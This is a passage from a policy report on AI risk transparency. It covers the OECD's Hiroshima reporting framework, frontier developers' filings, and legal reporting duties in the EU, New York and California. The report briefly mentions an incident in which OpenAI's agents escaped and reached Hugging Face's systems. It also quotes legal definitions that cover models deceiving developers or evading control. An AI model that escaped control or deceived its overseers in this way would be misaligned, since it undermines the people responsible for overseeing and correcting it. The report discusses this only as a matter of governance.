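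The OECD admitted that its broad definition of advanced AI sometimes made the reports hard to compare. The 20 filers included developers of frontier models and small teams that connect an existing model to a company's documents. A finding about what "most organisations" do therefore does not show what the four or five frontier developers among them do.

### The first findings from version 2.0

The OECD has published two blog posts on the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. The first, *Inside AI risk management*, explains that tick-boxes let readers count how many organisations claim a practice, while the free text shows how each one carries it out. The OECD plans a full analytical report covering submissions up to 15 January 2027. The original deadline was 1 September, so organisations that submitted in June 2026 will wait more than six months for that analysis.

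The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, shows what the new form makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Their use of agents ranges from a few internal research tools to agent features in thousands of product releases, in fields such as customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces. The OECD then counted how these 26 organisations deal with the risks:

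- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks that come from agents' capabilities.
- 16 (62%) describe how they deal with agents in risk management over a system's lifecycle.
- 8 (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including an agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other systems, as well as the model.

The drop from 77% to 31% is probably the most informative result so far, because an agent's dangers depend heavily on what it can reach. A model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage if it has a company's passwords and an open internet connection. By the OECD's count, 18 of the 26 organisations did not describe an assessment that covers all of this. The OECD's figures come from what organisations chose to write, so some may do such assessments without describing them.

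Company size does not seem to be the deciding factor. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise that checks which connectors each AI tool can reach and what the tool could do without human action.

The percentages give each organisation equal weight, so a company with a handful of internal agents counts as much as OpenAI. The 77% figure is therefore some evidence about organisations that volunteer to report on AI, but very little about frontier developers. Learning about those developers still requires reading their individual reports.

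Comparisons over time will have a similar problem. More than half of the 2026 filers were new, and more than a third of the 2025 filers had not returned. If the share of organisations that assess whole systems rises to 50% next year, companies may have improved, or a different set of companies may have filed. The OECD could avoid this by tracking the organisations that file every year, but so far only 16 have done so.

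### How three developers answered the same question

Frontier developers' reports differ mainly in how much the companies chose to write. The first question of Version 1, on how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, is a good test of this because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had each published a safety framework that answers it.

Anthropic answered in one sentence, which directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. The Hiroshima report itself includes none of the details, so readers have to look for them there and in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Transparency Hub, under this policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic adds security and deployment protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

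OpenAI summarised its Preparedness Framework in the answer itself. It wrote that it tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to record each model's capability level and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that scores "High" on capability requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

Microsoft wrote by far the fullest answer. It named three "tracked high-risk capabilities" from its Frontier Governance Framework:

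- Significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Significant help to someone attempting highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- The ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development.

Microsoft may deploy models with appropriate safeguards if it assesses them as low or medium risk. Models at high or critical risk need further review and mitigation before deployment. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can. It also describes separate categories for restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses of AI products.

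These answers accurately describe how each company organises its own policy, but a government could not compare them in a database. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft both use the word "high", but each has its own definition. In its answers on classifying and testing for risk, Microsoft also does not name any model that has gone through this process.

Anthropic and Microsoft both answered "yes" to whether they use incident reports to identify risks. Version 1 then had a question on how people can report problems. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub. Microsoft said that outside researchers submit concerns through its Security Response Center portal, expert teams assess them, and specialists coordinate the response. Staff usually do a review afterwards to improve the system. Employees can also raise concerns anonymously, and Microsoft pays rewards for some reported vulnerabilities in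 AI products.

On sharing incident information with others, Anthropic added that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities specific to frontier AI. It did so as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers sharing between companies rather than with governments, as a registry would.

Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 do little more than link to another page. The other six include the "yes" on incident reports, a statement that all staff receive security and privacy training, and a description of how users learn that they are talking to an AI. One of the links is unrelated to its question. Asked whether it prioritizes projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Anthropic linked to a section that highlights Constitutional AI, its method of training models on a set of written principles.

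Answering with links saves staff time, avoids contradictions between documents and takes readers to the most recent version, but it leaves the OECD with no fixed record of Anthropic's policy in April 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the page behind most of the links, now describes a two-document structure that did not exist when Anthropic filed. One document is a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. The other is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

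All three companies filed again in 2026, using version 2.0. This version has a tick-box for capability thresholds, so one part of their answers can be compared directly. However, a company can still give the thresholds themselves only in its own documents and not in the report, as Anthropic did in 2025.

OpenAI's 2026 report dates from the third quarter, when its agents also reached Hugging Face's systems. Version 2.0 did not require the company to mention this.

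### What the reports add to the companies' own frameworks

The largest developers' reports add little on dangerous capabilities because their answers on that subject come from frameworks that were already public. Microsoft presented its report as an overview of its practices. It also wrote that it had found "significant overlap" between the reporting schemes it deals with, particularly on risk assessment, mitigation, incident reporting and governance. This is evidence for a common form, at least for the general parts of a filing.

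The reports are more useful for learning how companies organise the work around those frameworks. Microsoft explained, for example, that product teams normally carry out manual attacks on their own products, while an AI Red Team independent of those teams tests products that the company designates as high risk. Outside experts help evaluate the most capable models for the three tracked capabilities. A regulator might well want to know who does the testing, which safety frameworks often cover only in general terms.

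Version 1 also included a question about the caveats that apply to risk metrics, and Microsoft's answer was unusually frank. The company wrote that evaluation methods have numerous limitations, which affect both its internal tests and outside benchmarks, and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. Companies have little reason to volunteer this in a product announcement. The answer also matters for how much weight a government should give any test result in a registry.

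Even a long Hiroshima report may give outside readers little useful information about incidents. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compiles what developers had disclosed. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, although Google's 28-page Hiroshima report had been public for about seven months. Either the institute did not use the report, or it found nothing there that it counted as such a framework. It did find a relevant commitment in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, under which the company aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

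The reports probably add the most new information about smaller organisations. MGOIT, for example, has no published frontier safety framework, and few journalists or researchers would study its policies, so its 22-page report may be the fullest public account of how it manages AI risks. Customers and business partners could learn from it.

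## What supporters want from the framework: a common standard or a way to learn

Supporters of the Hiroshima framework defend it for two reasons that are hard to combine. They say it could become a common international format, so that a company describes its risk management once for readers in many countries. They also say it helps organisations learn from each other and about themselves, because filing is voluntary, the reports are public and nobody scores them.

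Few supporters want the framework to be only a common standard or only a way to learn. *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025), a post on the OECD's blog, offered developers the chance both to "help establish the standard for responsible AI governance" and to learn from their peers. The two aims can coexist as long as what a company writes in its report has no consequences. A registry would change that, because governments would act on the entries.

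### The case for a common standard

The Japanese government has been the most open about wanting to expand the framework as a global standard. According to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the communications ministry and a driving force behind the Hiroshima process, said at a public event in Tokyo on 27 November 2025 that the G7, the OECD and all relevant countries shared this strategy. He hoped that the Friends Group, which was due to meet in March 2026, would help to open the framework to companies around the world.

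Japan has its own reasons for wanting this. A Cabinet Office official told the same audience that taking the lead in AI governance is one of four principles in the government's AI plan. Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was more uneasy, saying that a few strong companies dominate the technology while weaker competitors, such as the EU and Japan, lead on the rules, and that nothing guarantees the eventual winner will follow those rules. A form that American developers already fill in would give Japan at least some influence over companies it does not host.

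The March meeting produced an action plan under which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group supports workshops on the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Thailand's foreign ministry. Thailand was one of the supporting countries whose own organisations could not file when Bogen and colleagues checked. The plan also includes a study of how the framework could work alongside national governance frameworks. The Japanese ministry's overview of the plan lists three participants in the study: the ministry itself, Singapore's media and communications regulator, and Fayston, the South Korean preparatory school that files Hiroshima reports. This small study is the closest official work to the question of a common format.

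The OECD itself is more cautious. When it launched version 2.0, it said it was aligning the form with several risk-management systems to promote "interoperability and consistency". Interoperability here means that a company can reuse in one system what it has written for another. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, which the OECD hosted with the Japanese ministry, Infosys and Microsoft, participants discussed how voluntary reporting templates could complement national policies, a much more limited role than replacing national forms.

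Companies care about a common standard because they would have to do the duplicate work without one. Paula Goldman of the business software company Salesforce argued in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that fragmented regulation is one of the main obstacles to responsible use of AI, since countries define risk and transparency differently. Her colleague Aliki Foinikopoulou had called the framework "an effective global benchmark" in an earlier post, *Building a responsible AI future*. At the Tokyo event, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said that a global business needs common language and frameworks. She also expected the OECD discussions to shape future Japanese policy, and NEC wanted industry to have a say while the form was still being designed.

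These companies hope to write and check one account of how they test a model. Without one, they may have to describe the same process to several regulators, each with its own questions and definitions. A single account would work only if the regulators accepted it, and until they do, a Hiroshima report is an additional form. This is true even in Japan. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who organised the event, told the audience that filing does not in itself amount to compliance with the country's 2025 AI law, although it can help a company prepare.

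*From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* (2025), an industry contributor's post on the OECD's blog, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It compares Hiroshima reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks and says governments could "aggregate, compare, and build upon" the reports. It also cites internet coordination bodies such as ICANN, which manages domain names, and the IETF, which writes technical standards. These bodies began with voluntary coordination, and their work gradually became a point of reference for everyone.

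Neither comparison fits the Hiroshima framework very well. Banks publish standardised disclosures largely because their supervisors require it. Internet standards spread without such pressure, but a computer that ignores them can't communicate with the others, whereas a developer that ignores the Hiroshima form loses very little.

The practical case for the framework is stronger, because it already has the G7's backing, an institution to run it, a tested questionnaire and reports from most of the largest American developers. A new form would take years to acquire these. Before the questionnaire opened, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) had treated the Hiroshima Code of Conduct as a step towards a common framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

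### The case for a voluntary way to learn

Business at OECD, which represents employers and companies in the OECD's work, issued its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) on 14 April, the day before the first reports were due. It welcomed the framework as a "common format" that could make companies' measures easier to compare and help regulation become more coherent, on the condition that companies share information voluntarily, "at the discretion of individual organizations". It wanted closer alignment among regulators but did not propose requiring companies to send them Hiroshima reports.

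*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a University of Tokyo study, is the best evidence of what filers think. The researchers interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 companies to file. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviews were held online in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers, and all spoke anonymously and for themselves rather than for their employers. On 3 June the researchers presented their findings to most of the interviewees, along with government officials and academics, at a meeting in Tokyo.

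The interviewees had written their reports for five different audiences:

- **International bodies**, to be visible in AI governance and show that the company follows emerging norms.
- **Governments and regulators**, to earn trust and influence future rules.
- **Business customers and technical partners**, to support purchasing decisions and make responsibilities clear.
- **The general public**, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, to build trust and the company's brand.
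- **The company's own staff**, to create a shared understanding of how it governs AI.

A registry would mainly serve governments and international bodies. Even the companies that wrote with governments in mind hoped to shape regulation and show they were ready for it, which is different from wanting a regulator to hold them to their answers.

The strongest disagreement came at the June meeting, when the researchers showed a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of reports, and some participants objected. Ema and colleagues concluded that a report should earn a company "credit for transparency efforts", and that crude scores could drive companies away. They also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They still called verification of the published information a prerequisite, but suggested that external audits might belong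 in a separate scheme.

The reasoning behind this position is roughly that if a ranking or a regulator penalizes a company for admitting it has not yet introduced a safeguard, the company will write something vaguer next year or not file, since filing is voluntary. Readers would then know less than before. In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), Ema and colleagues, the same researchers, tell companies to write "Not yet implemented" rather than leave an answer blank, and assure them that readers will take this as a sign of honesty. That advice depends on such admissions not being used against the companies that make them.

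It is plausible that attaching consequences to the reports would make companies less candid, but there is little evidence for it yet. No government has attached consequences to a Hiroshima report, so nobody has been able to compare how companies write with and without them. It is also unclear how candid the reports are now. Koichi Takagi of the telecoms company KDDI told the Tokyo audience that filers mostly reorganise information they have already published, and that he had used ChatGPT to draft KDDI's answers. Such a report contains few admissions that a stricter regime could discourage. Microsoft's remarks on the weaknesses of its evaluation methods are a better example of what companies might stop disclosing.

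The study also has limits. Its interviewees were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the objections to ranking came from OpenAI and Google or from companies that no registry would list. The eight filers the researchers did not reach included Anthropic and all of the smallest organisations. (*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a set of slides from the Ema Lab at the University of Tokyo, shows Anthropic on the list of companies by July 2025.) The researchers support the framework too. They later wrote the handbook with help from the Japanese government, and Naohiro Furukawa of the AI company ABEJA said an invitation from Ema had prompted his company to take part.

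### What filers say they gained

Many of the Tokyo interviewees valued preparing a report as much as publishing it. The form covers security, law, research, ethics and communications, so no single department can answer all of it.

Several companies have described this in public. At the Tokyo event, Momoko Hosono explained how she had coordinated Fujitsu's research, ethics, quality and security departments and its overseas offices, which disagreed about what mattered most. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten said his company found it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. Some of the questions made Furukawa, who had been the only person responsible for AI governance at ABEJA since 2020, notice things he had overlooked. Others puzzled him, and he was unsure what the OECD meant by "unreasonable risk".

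Microsoft reported in the handbook that it now has processes it can reuse for other transparency reports. SoftBank said it had refined its internal rules on generative AI.

Filers also described external benefits. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said that after his company began to speak publicly about its work, it received more enquiries from institutional investors and more requests for advice from global companies. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, wrote in the handbook that the report helped it win the trust of clients who care about risk management. It also valued the chance to speak for smaller developers in a field where most companies have far greater resources. Neither account includes figures. If customers came to expect a Hiroshima report, that could give companies a reason to file.

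They are also the accounts of willing participants. The eight companies at the Tokyo event had about a minute each, and the moderator had asked most of them about their motives for taking part or the benefits. Whether they file again is a better test. By 30 November 2026, six of the eight had done so, but ABEJA and SoftBank had not. Preferred Networks, which was not one of the eight, had not filed again either. One possible explanation is that much of the internal benefit comes the first time, when a company discovers which department does what, and that updating the same answers a year later teaches it less.

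A registry would not provide these benefits, because a few people could complete an entry without the conversations between departments that filers found useful.

### Where the two aims conflict

The two aims conflict most when a regulator accepts a report in place of a legal filing. Companies would save work only if the common form replaced others, and a regulator would allow that only if it could rely on the answers, so it would need a way to penalise false or missing ones. Company lawyers would then check every sentence before submission, and the report would become the compliance file that supporters of a voluntary framework want to avoid. A common standard therefore cannot save companies this work without losing much of what other supporters value in the framework as a way to learn.

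One compromise would be to legally require companies to file the facts a regulator needs, such as dates and test results, and keep the descriptive answers voluntary. That would protect candour about methods and weaknesses, but companies would again have two forms to fill in, which would save them less work than a single form.

The aims also conflict in the design of the questions. Some Tokyo interviewees wanted a page limit because long reports were hard to read, and one participant at the June meeting thought the framework's credibility required some consistency. Others liked its vagueness. The loose definition of "advanced AI systems" let companies report on small language models, or on systems that look up documents before they answer, and the form could cover new products without revision. In the handbook, Ema and colleagues treat the freedom to report on a model, a service or a whole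 organisation as one of the framework's strengths. An international body would have to remove that freedom in a registry, because entries are comparable only if they describe the same kind of thing.

Version 2.0 moves toward being both a common standard and a way to learn. Its tick-boxes make answers easier to compare, which helps the case for a standard. Its separate paths for different roles match a proposal Microsoft made in the handbook in November 2025. Microsoft argued that such paths would improve both participation and comparability.

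But the OECD aimed the new version mainly at small firms. The French trade magazine Alliancy called the first year's total of 25 filers modest in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* (roughly, "Hiroshima AI is still looking for speakers to become a world standard"). If the goal is a standard that everyone uses, recruiting small firms is the obvious way to raise that number.

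The launch also showed how much the participants' interests differ. According to Alliancy, the model developer Cohere described trust as a condition for selling AI to companies and governments, while the online retailer Zalando talked about keeping its customers' trust. Only Microsoft's representative, Hector de Rivoire, talked about the kind of danger a registry would address. He warned that frontier models were advancing faster than anyone had expected, notably at finding software vulnerabilities, and said structured information sharing had become essential.

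As more firms like Zalando join, the framework becomes harder to adapt to Microsoft's concern. Stricter checks would burden small companies most, and Ema and colleagues count the absence of audits as an advantage for them. A question about the size of training runs would be irrelevant to nearly all of them. The OECD could still add a separate section for frontier developers, since version 2.0 already has one question that only model developers answer. The obstacle is more likely to be political, because frontier developers would have to accept a heavier burden than everyone else in a scheme they are free to leave.

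### The framework as a source for a registry

No one appears to have published a proposal to use Hiroshima reports, or the Hiroshima form, to supply a registry of frontier models. The idea extends the argument for a common standard, but the OECD, the Japanese government and the companies quoted above have not asked for it.

What supporters want from the framework comes close to a registry in places. Ema and colleagues hope that it will lead to a de facto standard for disclosure and allow "systematic monitoring", and the industry contributor on the OECD's blog wanted governments to aggregate the answers. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter have examined how version 2.0 overlaps with EU instruments, in a post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. But all of this concerns how organisations manage risk, whereas a registry would need companies to report on individual models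 or training runs.

Proposals for registries have developed separately from the Hiroshima framework. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), published before the framework opened, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues recommended that national governments create central databases of frontier models, with commercial and safety information about each one. Developers would have to register every qualifying model before releasing it to the public.

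## The case for building a registry on legally required filings

The opposite view is that a registry should start from what frontier developers must file by law, with the Hiroshima form as a public supplement at most. New York's legislature came close to this view in the RAISE Act, though it was writing a state law, not planning a registry. In the act's findings, as published by the New York State Senate, it accepted that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. But it found that some developers' information was not "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that disclosures had to be mandatory and standardized.

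### Why start from the law

A voluntary form is likely to miss the developers with the most to hide. A company with a good safety record loses little by filing a Hiroshima report, and one that has cut corners can decline with almost no consequences. Meta and Mistral AI have not filed, but that does not show whether either is hiding anything. If the law required the report, failing to file would be a violation and would give an official a reason to ask questions.

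The law can also cover companies that are ineligible to report to the OECD. New York's act applies to models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. A developer in the United Arab Emirates could not file a Hiroshima report under the OECD's eligibility rules, but it could be required to file in New York if its model ran there.

Companies can also word a voluntary promise so loosely that it commits them to very little. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface objected that the safety documents developers had published under the Seoul commitments said companies "may" or "aim to" share information with governments where they think it appropriate. She wanted legislation to back the commitments (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*).

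The OECD also tells organisations to leave confidential information out of their Hiroshima reports, so the reports can't include some findings that governments would want. If a developer found that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, governments would want to know at once, but a public report could alert criminals and competitors too. A regulator can receive such findings privately.

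Finally, companies have to prepare these filings anyway, so a registry that reused them would add little to their costs. The registry would also get information subject to legal deadlines and penalties. The quality of that information would depend on what each law requires, and those requirements differ considerably.

### What developers file in the European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to register training runs. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm. If the provider knows earlier that the model will meet the threshold, the two weeks start then, which can be before training has finished. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models.

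Most of the detail is in the EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard Model Documentation Form that a provider completes before it puts a model on the European market. It includes:

- the model's name, version, release date and responsible company
- its architecture, size, and input and output formats
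- how the company trained it, and on what data
- the compute and energy it used
- its licence and its intended uses.

Providers must keep the form up to date and store it for at least 10 years, but they send it in only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. A registry that needed the compute figure for every model would therefore depend on the AI Office asking every provider.

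The AI Office automatically receives more information about models with systemic risk. Providers that follow the code send the office their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework includes a forecast of when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far, with the reasoning behind it. Nearly every other filing describes only the past or the present.

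Before release, the provider also submits a Safety and Security Model Report on how it identified and analysed the model's risks, what it did about them and what outside evaluators contributed. It updates the report as risks change. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on severity, and is two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers date from a year later. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a registry that relied on European filings would have gaps until then. The code is also optional, so a company that shows compliance another way may supply similar information in a different format. That would bring back some of the inconsistency that a legal filing is supposed to remove.

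The new duties may have required less new writing than their length suggests. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not assess whether anyone complied, and a relevant passage can be vague. Still, the result suggests that the law mainly adds rules on who receives the information, by when, and what happens if it is wrong.

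### What developers file in New York

New York's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and must also register, publish a safety framework and report on internal use.

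New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). They file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

The act requires a registry of companies. Each developer files a statement giving its business names, addresses, three contacts and major owners, which for a privately held developer means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. DIGIT publishes the names of the developers that have filed. None of the required information concerns a particular model or training run, although the office may ask for more.

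A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Penalties for other failures can reach millions of dollars, which is also little for companies of this size. The threat of a public case by the attorney general may matter more to them. According to the National Law Review's compliance guide to the act, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

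**Transparency reports** are due at or before the release of each new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or evades control.

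Developers publish these reports on their own websites, and a system card that covers the required points is enough. New York's legislature wanted standardized disclosures, but it standardized only the topics. Someone comparing two companies' test results would still have to read two documents in two formats, as with the free-text Hiroshima reports. This weakens the claim that the law already produces better data.

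**Internal-use summaries** are the filing that a voluntary public form is least able to replace. Every three months, large developers send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The department's current guidance, as described in the National Law Review, sets the deadline at 30 days after the quarter ends. If a company began using a powerful model in January and assessed it that month, DIGIT would receive the summary by 30 April. That may be too late to prevent an accident, but it could be well before the public learns that the model exists.

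Incident reports have four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer must file the report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

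These four fields are clear enough to go straight into a database. The weakness is the definition of an incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the bar for that is very high. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

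It is unclear whether the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents would have met this test if the law had been in force. No injuries were reported, so the answer would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply got past its safeguards. A registry that took its incidents only from New York filings could miss the sort of event that led many people to want a registry.

### California and Illinois

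California has had nearly a year of filings under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York matched California's law deliberately. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

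The filings go to different places, however. California requires developers to send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to its Office of Emergency Services, and gives them longer than New York's 72 hours to report an incident. The main requirement New York adds is registration.

According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Illinois' SB 315, the law with the audit requirement, imposes transparency duties and requires incident reporting, as the other two laws do.

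The alignment between New York and California is the best evidence that separate jurisdictions can settle on common filings without an international form. One legislature copied much of the other's text, and companies can use one framework and one transparency report for both states. But both states are in the same country and regulate the same few companies, and they still set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

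### Congress has not displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal law has replaced these state filings. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a court could still strike down a state's filing requirement.

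President Trump also signed an order in June 2026 that created federal reviews of new frontier models, but Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the reviews are voluntary, so they do not give a registry the compulsory federal source it would need.

The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds, the security of model weights, incident response, and decisions about deployment and internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They would also undergo an annual compliance audit. Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", and listed model cards and incident reports among the duties.

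The original bill would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the start of December and that she may proceed without him. The revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

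Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, which improves the newer version's chances. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws.

The choice between the two versions affects how many American filings an international registry would have to handle. A single national standard would mean one. If stricter state laws survive, companies might file in Washington, Albany and Sacramento, and the registry would have to reconcile all of them. Supporters of strong state laws may accept that extra work. At a panel on 1 December, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress could set a national standard matching the strongest protections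 that states have adopted. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, also wanted a harmonized national approach, but his main concern was the costs of conflicting rules.

### Proposals for reporting to governments

Most state filings begin when a company releases a model or starts to use it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting earlier, and sets out what developers should report and who should see it. The team came from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind.

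Only governments would receive information about development, which covers the architecture, compute, data sources and filtering, training objectives and techniques of current and upcoming training runs. Developers would also describe the fields in which people use a model or soon will. In an appendix on cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues list the hardware, cloud providers and physical locations of the data centres used for training. These items would be particularly useful for checking an international agreement, because an inspector could compare them with other evidence of where large numbers of chips are.

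Governments, other developers and independent experts would have access to the rest, which includes safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Developers would also describe their safeguards and security practices, and report cases in which their own procedures failed or they had not adopted any. To discourage free riding, a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

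Under this proposal, national agencies would hold the data, perhaps with a cybersecurity agency receiving one part and a biosecurity agency another. Kolt and colleagues think a recipient needs secure systems, technical knowledge, independence and the authority to act. That authority would be especially hard for an international registry to acquire.

The national databases that McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed in the same year would be easier to run and would probably give governments a clean list of products. But developers would register models only before releasing them to the public, so the databases would do less about risks during training or internal use. Kolt and colleagues' version covers those risks. The FRONTIER Act is the main proposal before Congress, but its published outlines concentrate on frameworks, audits and incidents.

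Kolt and colleagues described both a voluntary and a regulatory route, and suggested that companies could begin voluntarily. They warned that if companies must disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less rigorously so that they have less to disclose. Their remedies include legal protection for companies that report and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. New York's act has such sanctions, and it requires large developers to commit publicly to assessing their models and then follow their own frameworks, but each company still decides how rigorously to test.

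Governments can also revoke legal reporting duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, who possessed the model weights, and the results of adversarial testing. This was the closest the United States has come to a federal record of training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State laws are harder to undo than an executive order, but an international body that relied on national filings would still lose part of its data whenever a government repealed its requirements.

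### Filings that differ and stay where they are

The main reply to these arguments is that legal filings, however good, do not form a registry, because they differ from one another and each stays with the authority that receives it. The table compares what a large developer would file in New York and, if it follows the Code of Practice, in Europe.

| Information | European Union | New York, from 2027 |
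|---|---|---|
| Company and owners | Contact details published | Registration with DIGIT, which publishes a list of companies |
| Release date | In the documentation form, on request | In a public report |
| Compute used in training | In the documentation form, on request | Not among the required items |
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Public, with some redactions allowed |
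| Risk assessment | Full model report before release | Public summary at release |
| Serious incident | Deadline varies, two days for critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 to an authority if lives are at imminent risk |

An international body could not fill in the same registry entry from both sets of filings. It could learn a model's compute from the AI Office, if the office had asked for it, but not from the items New York requires. Models above the EU's compute threshold but below New York's higher one would appear only in the EU filings.

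The best information is also the hardest to share across borders. DIGIT may choose to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", but the act does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, and limits on sharing confidential filings abroad are a known obstacle. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. A foreign government could learn from it that, for example, five incidents had occurred, but not which companies' models were involved.

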